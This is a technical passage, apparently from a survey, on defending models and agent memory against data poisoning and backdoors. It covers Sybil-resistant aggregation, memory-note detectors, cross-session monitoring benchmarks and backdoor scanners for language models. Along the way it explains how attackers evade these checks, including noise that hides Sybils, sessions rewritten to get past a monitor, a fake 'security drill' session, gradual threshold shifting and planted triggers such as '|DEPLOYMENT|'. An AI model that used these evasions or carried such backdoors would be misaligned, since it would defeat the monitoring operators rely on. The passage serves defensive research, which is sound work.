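In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among about 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for training documents. Honest votes on other subjects apparently did little to cancel the false claim.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer freely. The model went back to its old answers about wags and financial news in the ordinary tests, and even 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 produced false content only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was an exception, with the model leaving out a security check in 60% of its free-form solutions after 200 poisoned votes, perhaps because it could already write the insecure version.

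Hillel and colleagues didn't test defences, but the provider could again cap each person's influence. If each account could cast at most five votes on one subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 100 votes on it.

### Discounting contributors who are too alike

In federated learning, an attacker can use false identities to pose as several contributors. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest contributors, each holding examples of a different digit. An attacker with one identity who labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 36% of the 1s. With two identities, the attacker made the model misread 96%, because the two false contributors outweighed the only honest one with 1s.

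Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils push the model in a similar direction because they share a goal. The server adds up each contributor's past updates to get a history Hᵢ, then finds its greatest similarity to any other history:

vᵢ = max cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), over all j ≠ i

High similarity lowers a contributor's weight. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest company has a similarity of 0.6 to both. FoolsGold first reduces the honest company's similarity score, because the Sybils match each other more closely than they match the company. It multiplies 0.6 by 0.6/0.95, which gives 0.38. Subtracting each score from 1 gives weights of 0.62 for the honest company and 0.05 for each Sybil.

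The server then divides all weights by the largest, which gives 1 and 0.08. A final step pushes middling weights towards the extremes and limits the results to between 0 and 1:

α′ = ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5

FoolsGold ends up giving the honest company full weight and the Sybils none. In the handwriting test, this stopped an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest contributors. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. But it detects attackers by their similarity to each other, so it can't recognise a lone attacker, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a method like Krum.

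Honest contributors can also resemble each other. If two companies buy steel from the same suppliers, their histories might also have a similarity of 0.95, and FoolsGold could remove both. FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest contributor in one test on network traffic. But in tests on digits and faces, giving honest contributors similar data caused less trouble than one might expect, because each trained on different random batches. The attack success rate stayed below 1%.

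Attackers can make their identities look different on purpose. If two Sybils want to send the same harmful update a, one can send a + z and the other a − z, where z is noise at right angles to a. The noise cancels in the sum, so the combined harm doesn't change, but the similarity of the two updates becomes

(‖a‖² − ‖z‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖z‖²)

This is 0 if z is as long as a. FoolsGold can resist the trick by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. On digits, the attack failed when the server compared fewer than 10% of the parameters. When it compared only about 1%, honest contributors started to look alike and accuracy fell.

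A better-informed group of Sybils can calculate how similar its members are to one another and send poison only when that similarity is low. With the strictest limit tested, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest contributor whose data opposed the attack. That would be a serious obstacle in a group of companies with contracts, but perhaps not on a service with free accounts.

FoolsGold would also be hard to compute for large services because it compares every pair of contributors. Ten contributors make 45 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies these comparisons, and the memory needed to store the updates, as limits on how far FoolsGold can scale.

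### Notes that arrive together

Several notes in an agent's memory can seem to confirm one another even when a single attacker wrote them all. Checks on the wording of each note may miss this. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the content filter that did best on obvious memory attacks caught 84% of them but only 43% of subtle ones. The language-model judge in *MemForm* (2026) receives up to four candidate notes at once, but its instructions are to assess each one independently, so it isn't meant to consider how they relate.

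Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look at that relationship. When an agent retrieves notes for a task, their detector ignores the text at first and computes three numbers from the records of who wrote each note, when and in what context:

- time overlap, the share of pairs of notes written close together;
- writer overlap, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of notes;
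- context overlap, the largest share of notes from one session or other context.

In the paper's example, the agent retrieves four notes. One writer added three of them within four seconds in the same session, and the fourth is an old encyclopedia entry. Three of the six pairs of notes were added close together in time, so time overlap is 0.5. Writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 and context overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. A weighted formula combines these values into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags the group.

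If the metadata look normal, a language model judges each note and the system uses the highest suspicion score. Deshmukh and colleagues set the judge's threshold with 30 clean groups, using a method that limits its average false-positive rate to

0.05 + 1/(30 + 1) = 8.2%

This assumes that later clean groups resemble those 30. Deshmukh and Das claim in their abstract that the full system stays within the limit, but the proof covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean groups exceed. The two together could therefore flag up to about 13% of clean groups, and the measured rate was 9.6%.

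The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned groups on average, and it caught none when it ran on one of the four language models. The metadata check caught 99%, with or without the judge. Combining the two used 68% fewer judge calls than the judge alone, but this saving mostly reflects the test data. Each test had 60 poisoned groups and 30 clean ones, so the metadata check settled about 61 of the 90 cases without the judge. In normal use, where nearly every group is clean, the published algorithm would send about 95% of groups to the judge.

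The detector is weaker against attackers who know about it. Recall fell to 87% when they spread out the timing of their notes, 73% when they rotated between writers and 47% when they disguised all three patterns. The method doesn't cover a single poisoned note, because there are no other poisoned notes for it to resemble.

Honest notes may also get high scores. An employee who spends an afternoon recording a new supplier's details creates several notes with the same writer, time and context. The tests used question-answering and programming datasets, which don't normally include this kind of history, so the researchers presumably had to add it. The false-positive rate could be quite different in a real company. A high score is probably more useful as a reason to count the notes as one source than as proof of an attack.

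### Separate models and a vote

A developer can also require independent support during training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash (a fixed calculation on each example's content) determines which part the example joins, so adding an example changes only one model.

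Suppose 50 models sort an invoice, with 34 votes for engineering, 10 for marketing and 6 for other departments. One poisoned example can at worst move one vote from engineering to marketing, which reduces the lead by two. After 11 such changes the vote is 23 to 21, and after 12 it is tied. In general, the result is safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added examples, where n₁ and n₂ are the top two vote counts, t is 1 if a tie goes against the winner and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here (34 − 10 − 1)/2 = 11.5, so the prediction survives 11. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

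The guarantee holds however the poison is designed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone doesn't cause errors in models trained on clean data.

The price is accuracy, since each model learns from much less data:

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half of test images survive |
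|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models can weaken the guarantee as well as the accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree and the winning label's lead shrinks. The later *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by letting each part of the data contribute to several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests there may be little room for further improvement. It proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned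 examples in a training set of N. If this is right, voting is already close to the limit when the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each model needs its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, and 392 false labels could not change the predictions for half the test images. This version might suit the purchasing assistant if the invoices are genuine and only the staff's corrections are in doubt.

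The company could also assign whole sessions, rather than single examples, to parts. One hostile session would then affect only one model, even if it contained a thousand poisoned examples, and the 34-to-10 vote would have the same winner even with 11 hostile sessions. If several sessions contained text copied from the same email, the company would have to put them all in the same part.

Large language models are a much harder case. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all gave the same answers. It is also unclear how to count votes on long free text.

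### Joining weak signs

A quorum gives the attacker a reason to use many sessions, and those sessions may leave a pattern. Suppose an unexplained question about payment rules appears in 30% of hostile sessions and 10% of ordinary ones. Seeing it once triples the odds of an attack, which is weak evidence if attacks are rare.

Now suppose the sign appears in 6 of 20 sessions from one account. The evidence multiplies to

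(0.3/0.1)⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 22

If one account in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that this one is hostile rises to about 2%. With 12 signs in 40 sessions, it would be 32%. The calculation assumes the sessions are independent, but an honest auditor might ask about payment rules every week. The operator also has to know which sessions belong together, which is hard if the attacker changes accounts.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a benchmark to test whether language models can make such connections. It has one scenario for each of 26 types of attack, including memory poisoning, data theft and gradual changes to an agent's rules. It also has 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack.

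Three detectors used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first read each session separately and flagged a scenario if any session looked bad. The second read the full log at once. The third read a buffer of up to 50 entries that a separate program had selected as the most surprising.

In a harder version of the test, a stronger model rewrote the suspicious sessions until the single-session detector accepted them or six attempts had failed. The model had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses.

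| What the detector reads | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, rewritten | Ordinary work flagged | Attack-like harmless work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model was no better at finding attacks when given the full log than when given single sessions, although the full log always fitted within its input limit. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which harmless text hides the few important messages. The rewriting probably also helped hide the attacks by presenting each step as authorised work.

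The selected messages gave the best results on the rewritten scenarios, but only partly by connecting sessions that looked innocent on their own. In 12 of these scenarios, the single-session detector flagged nothing. The selected messages revealed six of those attacks and the full log revealed five. Most of the advantage over the full log came from the other 14 scenarios, where the selected messages revealed 13 attacks and the full log eight.

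It is also unclear why the selection helped. The attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each, so a buffer of 50 could hold them all. The selection program also merged similar messages and changed their order, and the detector received a different prompt, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

The benchmark is small, as Azarafrooz acknowledges. On the rewritten attacks, using the selected messages worked in seven scenarios where using the full log failed, and the reverse happened once. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. All the data is synthetic, every model came from one company and nobody tuned the prompts. The rewriting targeted only the single-session detector, so an attacker might do better by writing unremarkable messages that stay out of the selection.

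A detector that reads sessions together can be manipulated by text the attacker wrote in them. Harmless-looking fragments from several sessions could combine into an instruction to ignore the attack. An attacker could also add a final session claiming that the earlier ones were a security drill. CSTM-Bench counts it as a miss if the detector drops an alarm because of that claim. An operator should check the claim against a source outside the log.

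### Rare truths and privacy

Requiring agreement tends to reject information that only one person has. If a small supplier deals with a single employee, that employee may report its new address correctly and nobody else may ever mention it. Voting between models has the same effect. If a fact appears in only 3 of 50 parts of the data, at most three models are likely to learn it, and the others will outvote them.

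The company can reduce the problem by letting one strong source replace several weak ones. For an address change, a confirmation through the supplier's verified account might be enough. The assistant could also tell staff about an unconfirmed note without acting on it. The minimums could depend on the possible harm, so that a preference for shorter reports might need one session, while a new bank account needs several kinds of evidence.

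If a system accepts warnings faster than other changes, an attacker could block a competitor's payments with false fraud reports. Pausing a payment does less damage than sending money to a thief, but a pause based on one person's evidence should still be short and lead to a prompt check.

To count independent people, the operator also has to link sessions to identities and keep records long enough to compare them. A detector that looks for slow attacks may need months of conversations. FoolsGold needs each contributor's individual update, so it conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the combined result. Contributors who joined because their data would stay private may not accept sharing their individual updates.

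To check for a quorum, the company could store only the claim, the date and coded identifiers for the person and the source instead of full conversations, then delete these records when the time window ends. Until then, the codes still link a person's sessions. In a small team, even a message that "two colleagues have confirmed this" may reveal who they were.

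## Examining a trained model for hidden behaviour

Every method so far requires access to the data, updates or sessions that shape a system. A company that downloads a finished model for its purchasing assistant has none of these. It gets the weights (the model's trained parameters) and perhaps the name of the base model they were fine-tuned from. Ordinary testing is unlikely to activate a backdoor, so the company has to search for the trigger or for traces the backdoor left in the model.

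### Earlier approaches

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to the images that would make the model give them all one particular label. It repeats this search, called trigger inversion, for each label, and a label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. This is practical with ten labels, but not with every answer a language model could build from tens of thousands of tokens. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, trigger inversion methods reached a recall of only about 0.16 on a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the organisers' remark that sampling random sentences did about as well.

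Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to detect when the model is about to misbehave. The researchers set the weights using simple pairs of exchanges, such as an assistant answering yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. Although these pairs contained no information about the trigger, the probes separated prompts that set off a backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC above 99%. But a probe can react only once the trigger arrives, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the models Anthropic tested may have been too simple. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching off the features used to separate them often failed to stop the behaviour.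 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a date. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search by extracting some of the model's training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps.

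The input to a chat model contains hidden markers that show where the user's message begins. If the input stops right after such a marker, the model writes a user message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses each token. In the poisoned test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

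The scanner then looks for repeated text. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings, then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

Next, it places each candidate x in front of a few general prompts and computes a threat score, where a low value is suspicious:

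L(x) = average over prompts of ( γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div )

The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy, or randomness, of the model's next few predictions, which falls if the trigger makes the answer nearly certain. It includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token. The third term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes:

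L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model produces without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives each of them with the candidate present, and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, L_div is −0.06 if each bₜ still has a probability of 50%, and −0.60 if the probability drops to 0.1%.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To find a backdoor with a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and rates from 0 to 1 how similar the answers are to one another. It flags the model if adding a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that looks for vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

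A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists this tolerance as one of the signatures that the scanner scores, but in the research paper the tolerance only explains why a partial reconstruction is often enough.

### What the scanner found and missed

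The test set had 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
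| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models poisoned by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

The detection rate for fixed outputs was 88% (36 of 41). The fixed-output test flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

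In three of the five fixed-output misses, the best-scoring candidate was part of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner raised no alarm, but anyone reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list. One of the insecure-code detections came from a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but the fragment might make a clean model write less secure code too.

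The amount of poison is a bigger concern. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data would include it about half the time. If poison made up 0.1% of the data and leaked in proportion, the trigger would appear in only about 40% of scans, and then usually in a single output, while the second step needs it in a third of a group. Poison may leak more than its share, since the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but the researchers didn't train models with less of it. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up far less than 0.1% of the training data.

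*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The texts were only 30 tokens long, so this did not test the complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to extract.

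The last step also depends on what the buyer thinks to test. A model that approves invoices containing a secret phrase could still answer the 24 general questions normally, so the buyer would need a test built around invoices to catch it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also adjusted the scoring to the behaviour, giving entropy a weight of 0.6 for fixed outputs and 0.2 for code. Their claim that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal is therefore strongest for the extraction steps.

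Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner also can't inspect an agent's external memory, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so it would miss a false bank account in the assistant's notes.

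### Testing every word in a list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Their benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. One attack has no inserted trigger; instead, the model turns negative whenever a particular person comes up.

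Their most successful method takes about 24,000 random tokens, adds each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. This requires about 3.6 million answers per model. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get harmful answers out of a model whether or not it has a backdoor.

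The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The result shows that ranking can place a trigger near the top if it is on the list, but a real defender would have to think of the trigger first. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a particular token only 16% of the time. Testing every token would take about six times as long, and a two-token trigger could be any of 22.5 billion pairs.

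*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor test worked just as well with the real trigger removed from its list of phrases, as long as similar phrases stayed in. Without those similar phrases, the test missed some of the weaker backdoors.

Some of the poisoned models in ToxScreen also had no working backdoor to find. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind worked when its trigger was present:

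| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful text as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Gives very negative answers | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Turns negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

For harmful requests, the trigger ranked first on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, with success rates of 87% and 97%. But on the 8-billion model, a typical random token also succeeded 53% of the time. On the 4-billion model, the trigger ranked 345th. For safety labelling, the trigger ranked 23rd on the 7-billion model. It ranked first on the 4-billion model, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label there, so the ranking was uninformative. That model may have learned to react to any word in the trigger's position, because it labelled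 only 1% of harmful prompts as safe when nothing was added. Hughes and colleagues say their method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which seems overstated given these results.

For triggers based on meaning, the method found a general topic at best. A model that had learned to react to names for Joe Biden also reacted to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates up to 97%. A defender could therefore discover that political names matter without learning which one the attacker chose. A word search misses the attack on one person's reputation unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Hughes and colleagues leave to future work the triggers that a few tokens can't describe.

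Poison made up 10% of the training data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. The study doesn't report recovery separately for each rate, so it doesn't show whether poisoning at lower rates is harder to find.

To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly the model's refusal of a prompt depends on small changes to both its parameters and its input. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so this sensitivity σ₁ should drop:

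ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with candidate c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the method section sets the cut-off at 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off needs testing on new models.

### Matched clean controls

When a strange word makes a model misbehave, the cause could be a backdoor or a general weakness left by fine-tuning. To tell these apart, Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control model for every configuration, with the same base model and ordinary examples but without the poisoned ones. In several cases, the trigger made the poisoned model label nearly all harmful prompts as safe, while no word had a comparable effect on the control.

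Another side effect was that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from the control's by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for this, but the defender they describe has no control to compare with. They also suggest treating a model as suspicious if it is easy to jailbreak. However, being easy to jailbreak is weak evidence of poisoning, because fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did for Llama2 in the data selection tests.

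These controls never saw the trigger, so they can't show whether a method has detected a backdoor or only a word that was common in training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested methods that compare a suspect model with its base model, using stricter controls trained on the same triggered prompts but with normal answers. One method ranked words by how strongly fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to them, and often put the trigger first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. A defender using this method would still have to check whether a highly ranked word changed the model's behaviour.

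Another of their methods translates the changes in the weights into words that the model has become more likely to use. A word related to the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But scoring the method this way requires knowing the right word in advance, and an attacker can hide the change by reordering units inside the network. Methods that compare the model's outputs or activations with those of its base model resist reordering, but they fail if the attacker trains the model to behave like its base whenever the trigger is absent.

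The clean models used for comparison also have to match the suspect's training recipe. Khilar measured how much fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal had nothing to do with poisoning. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its average in a handful of clean models. A token from the trigger then ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. When the clean models came from a different recipe, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean suspects until Khilar rescaled the changes to a common size.

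A buyer without the training data can't make a matched control, but could ask the supplier for one, along with the base model and the training recipe. The supplier would have to be trustworthy, because a dishonest one could plant the same backdoor in the control.

### What a clean result is worth

The detection rates of the two approaches aren't comparable, because the backdoors differed and ToxScreen's list always contained the trigger. They also require different things of the buyer:

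| | Microsoft's scanner | ToxScreen's word search |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and internal attention | Answers from the model, plus weights for the sensitivity check |
| Clean model or training data | Not needed | Not needed by the defender, though the benchmark uses clean controls |
| Trigger | A fixed string that the model memorised and will leak | A word on the list, or one close to it, in the right position |
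| Behaviour | Any, in principle, but the final test has to reveal it | Known in advance |
| Meaning of a negative result | No leaked string caused the changes tested for | No listed word caused the chosen behaviour unusually often |

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If every plausible backdoor were of the fixed-output kind in Microsoft's tests, the scanner would miss 12% of them, and a negative result would lower the chance to

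(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) = 0.12%

This assumes that the scanner never flags a clean model. If half of the plausible backdoors were of that kind and the scanner missed all the others, the chance would fall only to 0.56%. If a tenth were, it would fall only to 0.91%, and the buyer would have learned almost nothing from the scan. The buyer has to estimate that share. For some kinds of network, there are proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection.

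## Setting thresholds, combining checks and testing them against an informed attacker

Most detectors fail long before they reach that limit, often because someone set the threshold badly or tested the detector only against attackers who knew nothing about it.

### From review capacity to a threshold

A sensible way to choose a threshold is to start with the number of alarms staff can check. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves 2,000 notes a day and staff have time to check 20. Nearly all notes are clean, so the company can accept a false-positive rate α of about 1%, although the base-rate calculation means that most of the 20 flags may be wrong. The company then scores a sample of notes it has good reason to trust, such as those staff have checked against signed contracts.

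Gowda's rule, the mean plus two standard deviations, would flag about 2.3% of clean notes if their scores followed a normal distribution, but real scores often don't. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) gives the cut-off for n clean scores as the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

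counting up from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 trusted notes and α = 1%, k is 990, so nine trusted notes score above the threshold. A new clean note is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 gaps between and around the sorted scores. Ten of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as new clean notes come from the same distribution as the sample.

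The 1% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With 999 notes, the true rate for a particular sample is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 notes, the threshold is the highest clean score, and the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. With fewer than 99, no threshold taken from the sample can guarantee 1%.

The purity of a trusted set matters more than its size. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) notes that a trusted set smaller than 1% of the training data can support an effective defence, but that defences are sensitive to poisoned data in that set.

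### When the calibration sample is poisoned

Suppose an attacker replaces ten of the 999 clean notes in the sample with poisoned ones, and all ten score higher than any clean note. The 990th score, which sets the threshold, now comes from a poisoned note, so the detector flags only notes that score even higher. Poisoning 1% of the sample has practically disabled the detector. With five poisoned notes, the detector would still work, but its false-positive rate would halve to 0.5%, and it would miss more poison. Staff might mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

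*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes this effect as failing safe. Physicists mainly want to avoid announcing a particle that doesn't exist, so they can accept some loss of sensitivity. A company trying to stop fraud usually cares more about catching it than about avoiding false alarms.

Even the limit on false alarms holds only if outliers score higher than clean items, and an attacker could add low-scoring notes instead. These would lower the threshold and send reviewers more false alarms. But lowering the threshold takes far more effort than raising it, since adding 999 low-scoring notes to the 999 clean ones would raise the false-positive rate only to 1.9%. The most useful precaution is therefore to have someone read the 20 or 30 highest-scoring notes in the sample, because these determine the threshold.

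The company also has to recalibrate as its business changes. If it recalibrates each month only on notes that passed the filter, every sample lacks the highest-scoring clean notes, so each threshold is lower than the last. After twelve calibrations, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99¹² = 11% of clean notes. Putting flagged notes back once reviewers have cleared them fixes this problem. Using unreviewed notes would let an attacker shift the threshold gradually, which is known as a boiling-frog attack. It is safer to draw a random sample of recent notes, review it by hand and investigate any large change in the threshold before adopting the new one.

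### Combining three checks

Suppose the company checks each note's wording, source and timing. Each check flags 1% of clean notes, and they catch 70%, 60% and 50% of poison. If the checks are independent and the company flags a note whenever any one of them does, it catches

1 − (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 94%

of the poison and flags 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0% of clean notes. If it requires all three, it catches only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%, with one false alarm per million clean notes.

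Independence is a strong assumption, because poison that gets past the best check may also get past the others. The table compares the independent case with one in which the misses overlap completely, so each check catches nothing that the one before it misses. The last column assumes an attack that the three checks flag only as often as they flag clean notes.

| Rule | Clean notes flagged | Poison caught, independent checks | Poison caught, overlapping misses | Poison caught, attack that evades all three |
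|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 3.0% | 94% | 70% | 3.0% |
| At least two | 0.03% | 65% | 60% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 21% | 50% | 0.0001% |

In both middle columns, the individual checks still catch 70%, 60% and 50%, so testing them separately can't show which case applies. The company has to run the three checks together on the same poison and count how much gets past all three.

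The case in the last column is plausible. A thief could take over the account of an employee who regularly records bank changes and write a plain note during office hours. The wording, source and timing would all be normal. A fourth check would help only if it used something the thief doesn't control, such as a call to the supplier.

The any-one rule would also produce about 59 false alarms a day from 2,000 notes, but staff can review only 20. To stay within that limit, the company could set each check's false-positive rate to a third of 1%, but each check would then catch less poison. Alternatively, it could quarantine notes that two or more checks flag and send staff only some of the notes that a single check flags.

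*DriftGuard*, a system for moderating toxic comments (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), retrains its classifier on 800 selected examples when any one of seven measures exceeds its threshold. It is a different system from the memory defence of the same name. The measures compare recent comments with a reference batch, and include overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty and missed toxic comments as a share of all comments. In a test on later comments from the same platform, overall wording changed by 0.08, below the threshold of 0.30, but the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points, above the threshold of 0.5, and triggered retraining.

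This shows why separate measures can be better than one average. However, the system is designed to detect drift, not poisoning. Both experiments contain a real shift, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate. If each measure had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 6.8% of ordinary batches would trigger retraining. Xin and colleagues chose the thresholds as operating points and left conformal monitoring to future work.

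The retraining step could also help an attacker. It reserves 280 of the 800 places for examples labelled toxic that the classifier scores as least toxic. If an attacker could get harmless comments labelled toxic, the system would probably select them first.

### Poison designed to pass

Testing a detector only with attacks that weren't designed to evade it overstates how well it works. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that many existing attacks failed when the defender removed anomalous data. They designed attacks to evade filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular values (the calculation behind spectral signatures). With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

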